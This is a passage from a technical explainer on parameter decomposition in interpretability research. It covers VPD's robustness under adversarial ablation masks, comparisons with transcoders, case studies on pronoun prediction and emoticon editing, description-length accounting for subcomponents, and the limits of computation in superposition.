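Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so a small increase can correspond to a large amount of compute. With all the subcomponents kept, the loss rises by only 0.01, but it took the last 18 percent of the original model's training to lower the loss by that much. The fourth row shows the result for 205 subcomponents per position. Those subcomponents alone predict text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. Their loss is 0.23 higher than the fully trained model's, so each token would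 take about a third of a bit more to encode.

The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of comes from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million features, which recovered 10 percent of the compute when it replaced a single layer's activations. VPD replaces every layer at once, but on a far smaller model, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well. VPD could have scored much better in the last four rows if its objective had included those masks. Bushnaq and colleagues left them out because training on them can make the scores almost perfect without capturing more of the model's computation.

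### How far the robustness goes

An otherwise identical decomposition without the adversarial term had a higher loss, especially when the masks removed most of the unimportant subcomponents. But the term provides only limited robustness. The table below shows the KL divergence from the original model after increasingly long searches for a harmful mask shared across 128 texts.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
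|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the masked model still writes text that makes some sense. After 160, its predictions are worse than uniform guessing: the divergence is above 10.8, the most that giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability could produce. Deleting every weight matrix gives a divergence of about 67.

The search achieved this by altering only subcomponents and delta components that VPD had marked as at least partly unimportant. The importances are therefore wrong as a strict claim about every combination of removals. Bushnaq and colleagues do not aim for complete robustness, because interference would make it impossible even for a good decomposition, but they think much more robustness is achievable. The shared mask was meant to rule out attacks that exploit the noise in a single text, so a failure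 on 128 texts at once probably reflects real flaws as well as interference.

### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the computation of an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input, activates a few features from a large dictionary, and uses them to predict the layer's output. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the predicted outputs of several layers.

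Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either transcoders or VPD's selected subcomponents and measured how much the loss rose. The loss rose less with VPD for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per reconstructed MLP layer, or the total number of weights in the active parts.

However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, whereas VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, which the test also used. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall lead disappeared. With 16 active features per layer, the best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

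These transcoders had a different weakness. When several layers are replaced at once, a transcoder can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain errors from earlier replacements. The table shows how much the loss rises for per-layer transcoders trained on one kind of input and tested on both.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
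|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A good imitation of a layer should work in both settings. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, so they failed when those errors changed. VPD allows less of this compensation because it runs the original architecture with part of the original weights, and its training already includes many kinds of partial removal. The comparison therefore supports the claim that VPD is more faithful, but not the claim that it gives the most accurate description for a given number of parts.

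Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether VPD's subcomponents are easy to interpret. They gave a language model five texts, four that activate a subcomponent and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

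### Feature splitting and repeated runs

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders tend to split features when given a larger dictionary. If VPD did the same, the number of subcomponents would depend more on the capacity it was given than on the network. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained it at half, one, two and four times the original capacity, from about 19,500 to 156,000 subcomponents. The number in use, this time counting those active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and accuracy also hardly changed. The number of live transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

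They then compared the output directions of the parts in small and large dictionaries. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57 percent closely matched more than one feature in a transcoder with about 32,000. Only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. The VPD result is weaker than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents were not very similar between runs and a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit.

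Runs that differed only in their random start show the same instability. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the detectors, 0.48 for the column vectors and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrices. Transcoders trained on the final output were no more consistent, but with the usual training to reproduce activations, per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions instead of a single correct one. If so, VPD can find a stable number of subcomponents even though the subcomponents themselves differ between runs.

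### A mechanism in constant use

VPD searches for parts that are rarely needed, but it can also find some that are needed almost everywhere. Each attention layer in the model has six heads, which draw information from earlier text in parallel. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time, though several may work together on the same task.

In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent that was important at 96.7 percent of positions and one key subcomponent that was important at 99.8 percent. Together they direct attention to the previous token and others just before it. Their weights are spread over several heads, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which is important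 at 16 percent of positions. The mechanism for attending to recent tokens is in near-constant use and has one rank-one piece in each of two matrices. Two such mechanisms in the same matrix would be harder to separate, because the objective does little to reward separating pieces that are always needed together.

### The princess and her crown

To see how subcomponents work together, Bushnaq and colleagues studied the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Predicting every word of the sentence involves hundreds of subcomponents, so they searched for the ones needed for this prediction alone. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for the sentence, penalizing the total importance and rewarding a high probability of "her".

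The simplest version used the new importances directly as the masks, so any subcomponent with an importance of 0 was absent. Only six subcomponents remained, in two pathways. The first starts at "princess" and runs through two subcomponents in the first MLP layer, then through a value and an output subcomponent in the last attention layer, which carry the information that the subject is female to the position of "lost". The second consists of two subcomponents in the third MLP layer, which respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

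The six subcomponents account for the prediction in several tests, but not when the rest of the model is masked adversarially. On their own they give "her" a probability of 0.895, and they still predict "her" if "lady" replaces "princess". Removing the last subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". Randomly masking everything except the six raises the probability of "her" to 0.969, but four steps of adversarial search over the masks lower it to less than 0.0005.

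When the search for importances included both random and adversarial masks, 150 subcomponents survived.

| Masks used to select the subcomponents | Number kept | "her", importances as masks | "her", random masks | "her", adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

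Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower the probability from the original 0.586 to 0.443.

The six subcomponents are enough to predict "her" only if everything else is removed. Suppose one other part of the network adds 3 to the score for "his" and another subtracts 3. With both removed, "her" scores higher than "his". If the masks keep the first and remove the second, "his" may score higher. So a description that holds under any combination of removals must include the part that subtracts, even though it doesn't directly contribute to "her". The original model also gives "her" a lower probability than the six subcomponents do alone, which suggests that the small set leaves out competing computations that the model performs.

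Some of the difference could come from the penalty on the importances, which was 1.0 in the run that kept six subcomponents and 0.09 in the run that kept 150. A second case suggests that the penalty is not the main reason. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model predicts the closing bracket in the text "< u , v >". With a penalty of 0.1, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict it after "v" without adversarial masks, while a similar prediction after "u" required 162 with adversarial masks.

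The bracket case also provides a check on which test is more trustworthy. Removing the relevant output subcomponents of the second attention layer from the original model lowered the probability of the closing bracket after "v" from 0.547 to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same subcomponents from the set of 158 that they had selected for this prediction with adversarial masks. The probability stayed at about 1.000 when they used the importances as masks, as if the layer did not matter, but fell to 0.021 when they used adversarial masks, close to the original model's 0.015.

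The apparent size of a mechanism therefore depends on the ablation test. Naming one of 9,972 live subcomponents takes about 13.3 bits, so the list of names for predicting "her" takes about 80 bits under the lenient test and about 2,000 under the strict one, with the same sentence, weights and dictionary. The lenient test measures how few subcomponents can produce the word, while the strict test comes closer to measuring how many are involved in producing it. A longer adversarial search might well require more than 150 subcomponents.

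For "The prince lost his crown", the adversarial test kept 160 subcomponents. These included 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence, at the same positions, but not the pathway for a female subject. Without adversarial masks, six subcomponents were again enough, and these six also predicted "his" on the princess sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as a hint that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

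### Rewriting the emoticons

If a subcomponent does only one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They could not just link the colon to "o", because most colons are not part of emoticons.

The researchers found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the opening characters of emoticons and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They chose one, kept its detector, and replaced its column vector with a vector that strongly raises the score for "o". The edit needed no training and worked, though it had some effect on other predictions.

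The manual edit was compared with LoRA adapters, small low-rank changes to a weight matrix that are commonly used to fine-tune models. The adapters changed the same matrix and learned to predict "o" after an emoticon's opening character while leaving other predictions alone. With 10 examples, the adapters had a better trade-off than the manual edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but a worse one on text in general. With 947 examples, they were better on both. Goodfire, the company that led the work, calls the side effects similarly low in its *Paper Summary* but acknowledges a performance gap.

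The manual edit was the first technique they tried, and it could be useful where labelled examples are scarce. But they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. The test also counts emoticons only in places where the chosen subcomponent is active, so it would not reveal any that the subcomponent misses. The adapters' training examples came from the same places. The experiment is good evidence that this subcomponent has a narrow job, but weaker evidence about the other ten thousand.

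VPD is also hard to tune. Bushnaq and colleagues report that each new model usually requires extensive adjustment of the importance penalty, the learning rate and the step size of the adversarial search. They consider 67 million weights small, and suggest that better adversarial searches and importance predictors may help with larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, calls VPD the state of the art and proposes another parameter decomposition, grounded in activation space and intended to scale.

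## How many bits one component costs

Bushnaq and colleagues published enough figures for their language model to estimate both its per-input cost and its dictionary cost, part by part.

### Naming the subcomponents in use

At an average position, 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents are in use. Naming one takes $\log_2 9{,}972$, or 13.3 bits, so a list of 205 names takes about 2,720 bits. But a list also has an order, which carries no information here. A code that specifies only the set takes

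$$\log_2\binom{9972}{205} \approx 1{,}440 \text{ bits}.$$

Strengths at 8 bits each would add 1,640 bits, though a receiver who has the text and the dictionary could calculate them.

Both codes treat all subcomponents alike, although the network uses some almost everywhere and others very rarely. A better code reports separately whether each subcomponent is in use, and spends fewer bits on whichever answer is usual. For a subcomponent in use at a fraction $f$ of positions, the report takes on average

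$$H(f) = -f\log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

bits. With 205 subcomponents in use on average, these reports add up to at most about 1,440 bits per position, and they come to less if some subcomponents are more common than others.

The choice of code matters most for subcomponents in constant use. The table compares the two codes over a million positions. The last three rows are the second-layer attention subcomponents that direct attention to punctuation and recent tokens.

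| Subcomponent | Positions where it is in use | Bits in a list of names | Bits in separate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rare one | 0.1% | 13,300 | 11,400 |
| Key, punctuation | 16% | 2,130,000 | 634,000 |
| Query, recent tokens | 96.7% | 12,800,000 | 209,000 |
| Key, recent tokens | 99.8% | 13,300,000 | 21,000 |

A code that lists the names of the active subcomponents uses a thousand times as many bits for the key subcomponent for recent tokens as for the rare one. A code that reports separately whether each subcomponent is active uses less than twice as many, and would use none for the key subcomponent if it were active at every position. The second code is shorter, so it is the better choice under the minimum description length principle, but the published formulas for parameter decomposition all use names of equal length.

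The figure of 205 also applies to only one level of accuracy, and a stricter limit on the loss would require more subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the single importance value with a cut-off scale, which would predict how accurate a description must be before it has to include a given subcomponent. One decomposition could then give descriptions ranging from short and rough to long and exact.

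### Writing down the dictionary

In this model, the MLP matrices are 768 by 3,072 and the attention matrices are 768 by 768. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector, which together contain 3,840 numbers. Doubling the column and halving the row gives the same matrix, so one number is redundant and the piece has 3,839 free numbers. A rank-one piece of an attention matrix has 1,535.

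The 9,972 live subcomponents would contain 15 million numbers if all were of the smaller kind and 38 million if all were of the larger kind. The 24 original matrices contain 28.3 million weights. The published counts for the second layer narrow the range for the subcomponents somewhat. Its query, key, value and output matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 live subcomponents, which leaves 462 for the MLP matrices. The layer's dictionary therefore has about 2.4 million numbers, a third as many as the layer has weights.

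Bushnaq and colleagues give no such breakdown for the other layers, but VPD had only 3,072 attention subcomponents available in each layer, so at least 637 of the first layer's live subcomponents and 400 of the last layer's must belong to MLP matrices. The full dictionary therefore has between 18.8 and 37.4 million numbers. If every layer's subcomponents were divided in the same proportions as the second layer's, the total would be 27.8 million, almost the same as the number of weights. This estimate is doubtful because the second layer's decomposition may be faulty.

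A dictionary of low-rank pieces can be as long as the weights it describes, because the saving from low rank disappears once there are enough pieces. Rank-one pieces take more numbers than the matrix has entries once there are 385 of them for a 768-by-768 matrix, or 615 for a 768-by-3,072 matrix.

The extra numbers specify one split of the matrix from the many that give the same sum. The three-by-three matrix of rank two in the first section has eight free numbers, because its rank fixes the ninth entry once the others are known. Its two rank-one pieces have five free numbers each, or ten in all, which is two more than the matrix. In general, $r$ rank-one pieces that sum to a matrix of rank $r$ have $r(r-1)$ more free numbers than the matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix of full rank, that is 589,056 extra numbers, about as many as the matrix itself has, so about half of such a dictionary would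 describe the choice of split rather than the network.

The live subcomponents also do not fully reproduce the weights. The second layer's query matrix has fifteen live subcomponents, each of rank one, so their sum has rank at most 15. If the matrix is close to its full rank of 768, most of it must be in the delta component or in subcomponents that count as dead because they seem unnecessary on every input. Writing down all 38,912 subcomponents would take 121 million numbers, more than four times as many as the original weights. The dictionary of live subcomponents is shorter because it describes only the parts the network appears to use.

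At 8 bits per number, the live dictionary takes between 150 and 299 million bits, compared with 226 million for the original matrices. At 1,440 bits per position, the per-input descriptions together exceed the dictionary's size after 100,000 to 210,000 positions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition on 13 billion tokens, so the dictionary averages at most about 0.02 bits per token. This explains why they leave the dictionary out of their calculations.

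For a single subcomponent, though, the dictionary entry can account for most of the total bits. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix takes 30,700 bits in the dictionary at this precision. If it is in use at one position in 1,000, the reports of its use add up to that many bits only after about 2.7 million positions. A subcomponent of an attention matrix that is in use at every position takes 12,300 bits in the dictionary and none afterwards, because its use never has to be reported.

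### More use, more precision

The choice of 8 bits per number was arbitrary, and the right precision may differ between subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues' argument for the logarithm in VPD's frequency penalty shows how precision could depend on how often a subcomponent is used.

Rounding a subcomponent's numbers to $b$ bits moves it by some distance $\delta$ from its exact value, and each extra bit halves this distance, so $\delta \approx a_1 2^{-b}$. Suppose that the move adds an error $p(\delta)$ to the output at every position where the subcomponent is important, and no error elsewhere. If there are $N$ such positions, the total added error is $N\,p(\delta)$, which has to stay below some limit $\varepsilon$. For small distances, the error grows as a power of the distance, $p(\delta) \approx a_2\delta^n$. Solving for $b$ gives

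$$b > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 N + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{a_2}{\varepsilon} + \log_2 a_1.$$

Only the first term depends on how often the subcomponent is used. The power $n$ would normally be 2 because the error is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. If the decomposition reproduced the original output exactly, the error would be zero, and moving a subcomponent slightly in either direction could not lower it, so the error could not grow in proportion to $\delta$. VPD's output is not exact, so $n = 1$ remains possible.

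With $n = 2$, each number in a subcomponent used at every position needs about 5 more bits ($\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 1{,}000$) than each number in one used at one position in 1,000. Over the 3,839 numbers of an MLP piece, this adds up to about 19,000 bits, compared with about 38,000 for $n = 1$ and 9,600 for $n = 4$. So a subcomponent in constant use may take almost no bits per input, but its dictionary entry may take more bits than others.

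The same half-logarithm appears in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between statistical models. Written in bits, it adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ for each parameter fitted to $N$ observations, because more observations justify stating the parameter more precisely. After 1,000 tosses of the bent coin, the estimated chance of heads is uncertain by about one percentage point, so stating it more finely gains little. Four times as many tosses would halve the uncertainty and justify one more bit. In the argument for VPD, the positions where a subcomponent is important correspond to the tosses.

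VPD's frequency penalty uses this result but multiplies the logarithm by the number of times the network uses a subcomponent, as if the sender wrote out the subcomponent again for each use. If the sender transmitted the dictionary once, the 19,000 additional bits would count only once. The penalty also gives MLP and attention subcomponents the same weight, although an MLP subcomponent has two and a half times as many numbers.

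The derivation assumes that rounding a subcomponent does no harm where the subcomponent is unimportant. This is doubtful, because an importance of 0 only means that one can weaken or remove the subcomponent, whereas rounding also changes what it detects. In the first section's example, piece A has the detector (1 0 1), which gives 0 on the input (0, 1, 0). If rounding turned the detector into (1 0.01 1), the piece would respond slightly to that input. If such errors did as much harm as errors at important positions, every subcomponent would need the same precision, and the 19,000-bit difference would disappear.

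Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that $p$ is about the same for every subcomponent and every position. With $n = 2$, a subcomponent whose errors were four times as harmful as another's would need one more bit per number, the same increase as if the network used it four times as often. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence that frequency can affect precision than as an estimate of how many bits a particular subcomponent needs.

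### Precision in whole networks

Some of a subcomponent's 3,839 numbers may hardly affect the output. Urdshals and colleagues account for this in whole networks by measuring how much of the space of possible weights performs equally well.

The code gives a short description to any behaviour that many weight settings produce. If the settings within the tolerated error fill 1/1,024 of the space, specifying that region takes 10 bits. For an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters, the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid whose volume scales as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, so halving the error adds $d/2$ bits. In a neural network, some changes to the weights have little or no effect, so the region is larger and its volume scales roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is less than $d/2$.

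Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with three models, each with two weights. In the first, both weights matter in the ordinary way, and $\lambda$ is 1. In the second, one weight has no effect, and $\lambda$ is ½. In the third, the acceptable settings form a more complicated shape, and $\lambda$ is ¼. Reducing the tolerated error by a factor of 1,024 adds 10 bits in the first model, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third.

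Urdshals and colleagues also find that the best balance between accuracy and length comes from letting the error per data point fall in proportion to $1/N$, which keeps the total error roughly constant as the data grow. This supports the fixed limit on total error in Bushnaq and colleagues' argument. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, some two-part code uses only about $\lambda\log_2 N$ bits more than a code based on that distribution. For an ordinary model, this excess is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits per parameter.

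The figure of 19,000 bits is therefore based on the assumption that all 3,839 numbers affect the output in the ordinary way. If half of them had no effect, the difference would be about 9,600 bits. The learning coefficient could in principle correct for this, but Urdshals and colleagues estimate it only for whole networks. Their estimates depend on the settings of the estimation method, and the true values for large language models are unknown. Both formulas also omit or simplify constant terms, so they are better for estimating how the number of bits changes with use or tolerance than for estimating the total.

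### Grouping subcomponents into components

So far the unit has been the subcomponent, but a mechanism may consist of several. Bushnaq and colleagues group them with an algorithm that minimises

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions where group $i$ is in use, and $r_i$ is the group's rank summed over its matrices. A group is in use when any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01.

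The sum has the same form as APD's formula, but $\alpha$ has a new meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two kinds of receiver. One receives descriptions of a whole dataset and already has the dictionary, so it needs only the names of the groups in use. The other receives the description of a single input in isolation and needs the matrices themselves. The description length of the matrices is proportional to their rank, and $\alpha$ sets how much that length counts relative to the names.

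If $\alpha$ were literally the number of bits in a rank-one matrix, it would be at least 12,300 at 8 bits per number. Two equally common subcomponents would then merge only if each was in use at more than 99.9 percent of the positions where the other was. With $\alpha$ at 8, the threshold is about 55 percent. The experimenter therefore has to choose $\alpha$ according to how much grouping seems useful, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune it carefully.

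The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and calculates how much $L$ would change if it merged each possible pair. Merging has three effects: all the names become slightly shorter because there is one fewer group, positions that needed both groups now need only one name, and positions that needed only one of the groups now include the rank of both. The calculations for the last two effects should use the number of positions where at least one of the two groups is in use. Bushnaq and colleagues' printed formula instead uses the symbol they define as the number where both are in use, which would greatly overstate the benefit of merging unrelated groups.

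Always choosing the best merge could lead to a poor grouping later, so the algorithm ranks the pairs and picks one at random, with a strong preference for the top of the ranking. It picks the best pair about 18 percent of the time and one of the best five about 63 percent of the time. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging began to increase $L$.

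Names of equal length also cause a problem here. Suppose two subcomponents are each used at one position in 1,000, and never at the same position. Merging them saves no names and doubles the rank wherever either is used. But it slightly shortens every other name in the dictionary, and with 205 names per position, the merge saves bits overall if $\alpha$ is below about 15. If each group were instead encoded separately according to its frequency, the merge would save bits only for $\alpha$ below about 1. Minimizing the published cost function can therefore group unrelated rare subcomponents.

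The algorithm can also miss subcomponents that belong together, because it only counts whether they are in use at the same position. In the princess sentence, the value subcomponent in the pathway for a female subject is in use at "princess" and the output subcomponent at "lost", so the algorithm does not count them as working together in that sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an induction head, whose query and key subcomponents may never take part in the same computation at the same position.

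VPD assigns importances to subcomponents before grouping them into components, so its ablation test can remove one subcomponent while keeping another from the same component. Two subcomponents that cancel each other out therefore both count as important, even though a single component containing both could count as unused. Grouping subcomponents during training might reduce the number of bits needed per input, though it is unclear by how much.

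Some of the groups are interpretable. One contains a value subcomponent in the second layer and two in the third, all of which respond mainly to left angle brackets. Together they have 4,605 free parameters, or about 37,000 bits at 8 bits each. But the groups are hardly more reproducible than single rank-one subcomponents, with an average similarity between runs with different random starts of 0.32, compared with 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups in their own analysis because they could usually interpret the subcomponents one at a time.

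### Rank as a measure of simplicity

All these methods use rank in some way to measure how simple a part is. Rank is convenient, but it can overestimate or underestimate complexity. The 768-by-768 identity matrix has the highest possible rank, though it only copies its input. A matrix can have rank one whether its detector has a single nonzero entry or 768 unrelated entries.

Rank can also hide several mechanisms in one piece. If two rank-one matrices share a column vector, their sum still has rank one, because

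$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network, called ping pong superposition, that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21. Only one circuit is active at a time, and each group of eight shares the same input or output neurons. The eight circuits in a group therefore sum to a single rank-one matrix, which the importance penalty alone would not split into separate circuits.

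Description length gives no clear reason to separate the circuits either. Eight combined pieces take up an eighth as much dictionary space as 64 separate ones, and naming one takes 3 bits instead of 6. Separating them saves bits only on precision. A combined piece is used eight times as often as a single circuit, so with $n = 2$ it needs 1.5 more bits per number. If the sender transmits the dictionary once, this saving is far too small to make the 64 pieces shorter in total. But the separate circuits do give a shorter description if the receiver gets each input's matrices in isolation.

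VPD's frequency penalty corrects for this case, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that rank may fail in other ways they haven't noticed. They wrote in May 2026 that the field had no principled, general measure of how computationally simple a subcomponent is.

### The description length of a computation

Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, including its nonlinear steps, rather than of the activations or the weights in use. They regard the description length of the weights in use as a proxy for that of the computation.

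The model's loss of 2.71 nats means that a token of new text can be encoded in about 3.9 bits using the model. The per-input cost of specifying which subcomponents are in use at one position is much larger, at 1,440 bits. Yet the set adds no new information, because a receiver who had the text, the model and the network that predicts the importances could compute it without receiving any more bits. The 1,440 bits measure how much of the dictionary one has to consult to follow the computation.

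They also leave out how the subcomponents interact. Suppose two of them feed the same ReLU neuron, one adding 2 and the other subtracting 3. The first alone gives an output of 2, but the two together give 0, so the first subcomponent's effect depends on whether the second is in use. With 205 subcomponents in use, there are about 20,900 pairs, and a full description of the computation would have to cover every pair that interacts strongly.

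Bushnaq and colleagues expect most pairs of subcomponents to interact weakly, since unrelated mechanisms that disturbed each other would make the network's predictions worse. As a rough test, they measured how often two subcomponents contribute strongly to the same MLP neurons at the same position. Most values were small. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents in the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The measure does not show how much these interactions change the model's output.

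Bushnaq and colleagues expect the subcomponents that are almost always in use to be among those that interact with almost everything. The weights may be a particularly poor guide to the length of the computation for these subcomponents, because one that takes 12,300 bits to write down could change the effect of thousands of others.

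## Whether superposition prevents charging bits to one mechanism

The last section treated each subcomponent's bits as its own, but superposition gives a reason to doubt that this makes sense. If every weight is used by many mechanisms, then no weight belongs to the network's goal alone. A network's description length is the number of bits needed to encode its weights, so it seems that no bits belong to the goal alone either. Counting a weight's bits toward every mechanism that uses it would count the same bits many times. Dividing them among the mechanisms would require a rule, and the network doesn't determine one. If this objection is right, better decomposition methods would not help, because the quantity they are meant to measure does not exist.

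### Shared weights, separate mechanisms

Braun and colleagues chose to look for mechanisms among vectors of weights partly because such vectors can overlap. A mechanism does not need any weights to itself. It can consist of a part of every weight, as in this example:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}
+
\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}.
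$$

Both pieces contribute to all four weights, including the 0, which is the sum of 1 and −1. Yet only the first piece affects the output for the input (1, 1), and only the second does for (1, −1), because the other piece's detector gives 0. Deleting the unused piece would change every weight but not the output.

Mechanisms that share weights can therefore still be separated. But the example is easy because its two detectors are at right angles. In superposition there are too many detectors for all of them to be at right angles, so unused mechanisms respond slightly to irrelevant inputs. The reply to the objection works only if a network can keep these responses small while computing more functions than it has neurons.

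### Computing more functions than there are neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can compute in superposition on a simple task. The network receives $m$ features, each on or off, and must report whether both features in each pair are on (the AND of the pair). The straightforward solution uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

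Their design connects each neuron to a random selection of inputs and gives it an offset of −1, so that it stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are on. The average of all the neurons that connect to both input 2 and input 5 indicates whether both inputs are on. Suppose 50 neurons connect to both, and three of those also connect to input 9. If inputs 2 and 5 are on, all 50 neurons give 1 and the average is 1. If inputs 2 and 9 are on, only the three give 1, and the average is 0.06 instead of 0. The error stays small as long as few inputs are on at once.

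For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of $\log m$. But as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, $(\log_2 m)^8$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. An error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, so, ignoring constant factors, the network needs five times as many neurons as there are pairs of inputs. The theorem therefore describes extremely wide networks, and the plain solution may be smaller at any realistic size.

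If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width grows roughly as $\sqrt m$. The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$, which matches its result for deep networks. In a deep network, small errors would build up, so Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with a layer that only corrects errors.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks, or circuits. They argued that $T$ circuits with $n$ weights each fit into one large network with about $zTn$ weights, apart from logarithmic factors, if no more than $z$ circuits are active at once. Their calculation for networks with several layers turned out to be wrong, because the noise grew too fast from layer to layer. Linsefors and colleagues (2025) corrected the design in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. From the second layer on, the weights of their large network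 are

$$W^l = \sum_{t=1}^{T} E^l_t\, w^l_t\, U^{l-1}_t.$$

Here $w^l_t$ contains circuit $t$'s own weights in layer $l$. $U$ reads the circuit's activations out of the large network's neurons, and $E$ writes the result back. This supports the reply to the objection, because the large matrix is a sum with one term per circuit even though the circuits share neurons and weights.

To limit interference between circuits, Linsefors and colleagues copy each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and average the copies. Two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. With ten copies, a neuron in another circuit can therefore shift the average by at most a tenth of that neuron's activation. The researchers also assume that small disturbances leave an inactive circuit's ReLUs at zero, so the circuit passes nothing on.

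Some noise still gets through. Active circuits disturb inactive ones, and in the next layer the inactive circuits' weights, which are still part of the matrix, carry part of the disturbance back into the active ones. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit, relative to its signal, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{z\,T\,d^2}{D^2}},$$

where $d$ is the width of a circuit and $D$ the width of the large network. (The error also grows slowly with depth.) A network 10,000 neurons wide has room for 1,000 circuits of width ten with their own neurons. If it contains 10,000 of them instead and four are active, the formula gives an error of 0.2. With 250,000 circuits, the error is as large as the signal.

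To keep even the worst errors small, the number of circuits must stay below about $D^2/(z^2d^2)$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A layer of the large network has $D^2$ weights and a layer of one circuit has $d^2$, so the circuits together must have fewer weights than the network that contains them. By contrast, the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width.

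The practical limit may be much tighter. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the design with hand-written weights, and according to a comment there, it works when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. Under that limit, a network 500 times as wide as a circuit can hold 1,000 circuits, only twice as many as would fit without superposition. A network 5,000 times as wide as a circuit can hold 100,000, twenty times as many as would fit without superposition.

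### Whether training produces such networks

Training might not find anything like these designs. The main trained example used to be a network with 50 neurons, trained to compute 100 functions, on which Braun and colleagues tested APD. They took its low loss as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

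The network receives its inputs as 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions are not quite at right angles, so the connection around the neurons returns each input mixed with small amounts of the others. The neurons therefore have two jobs, to compute the ReLU functions and to compensate for the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training the neurons alone on the target

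$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the mixing. A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average loss of 0.0833 per function. The original network beats this, but when Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the trained network no longer did so on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage when they continued its training without it.

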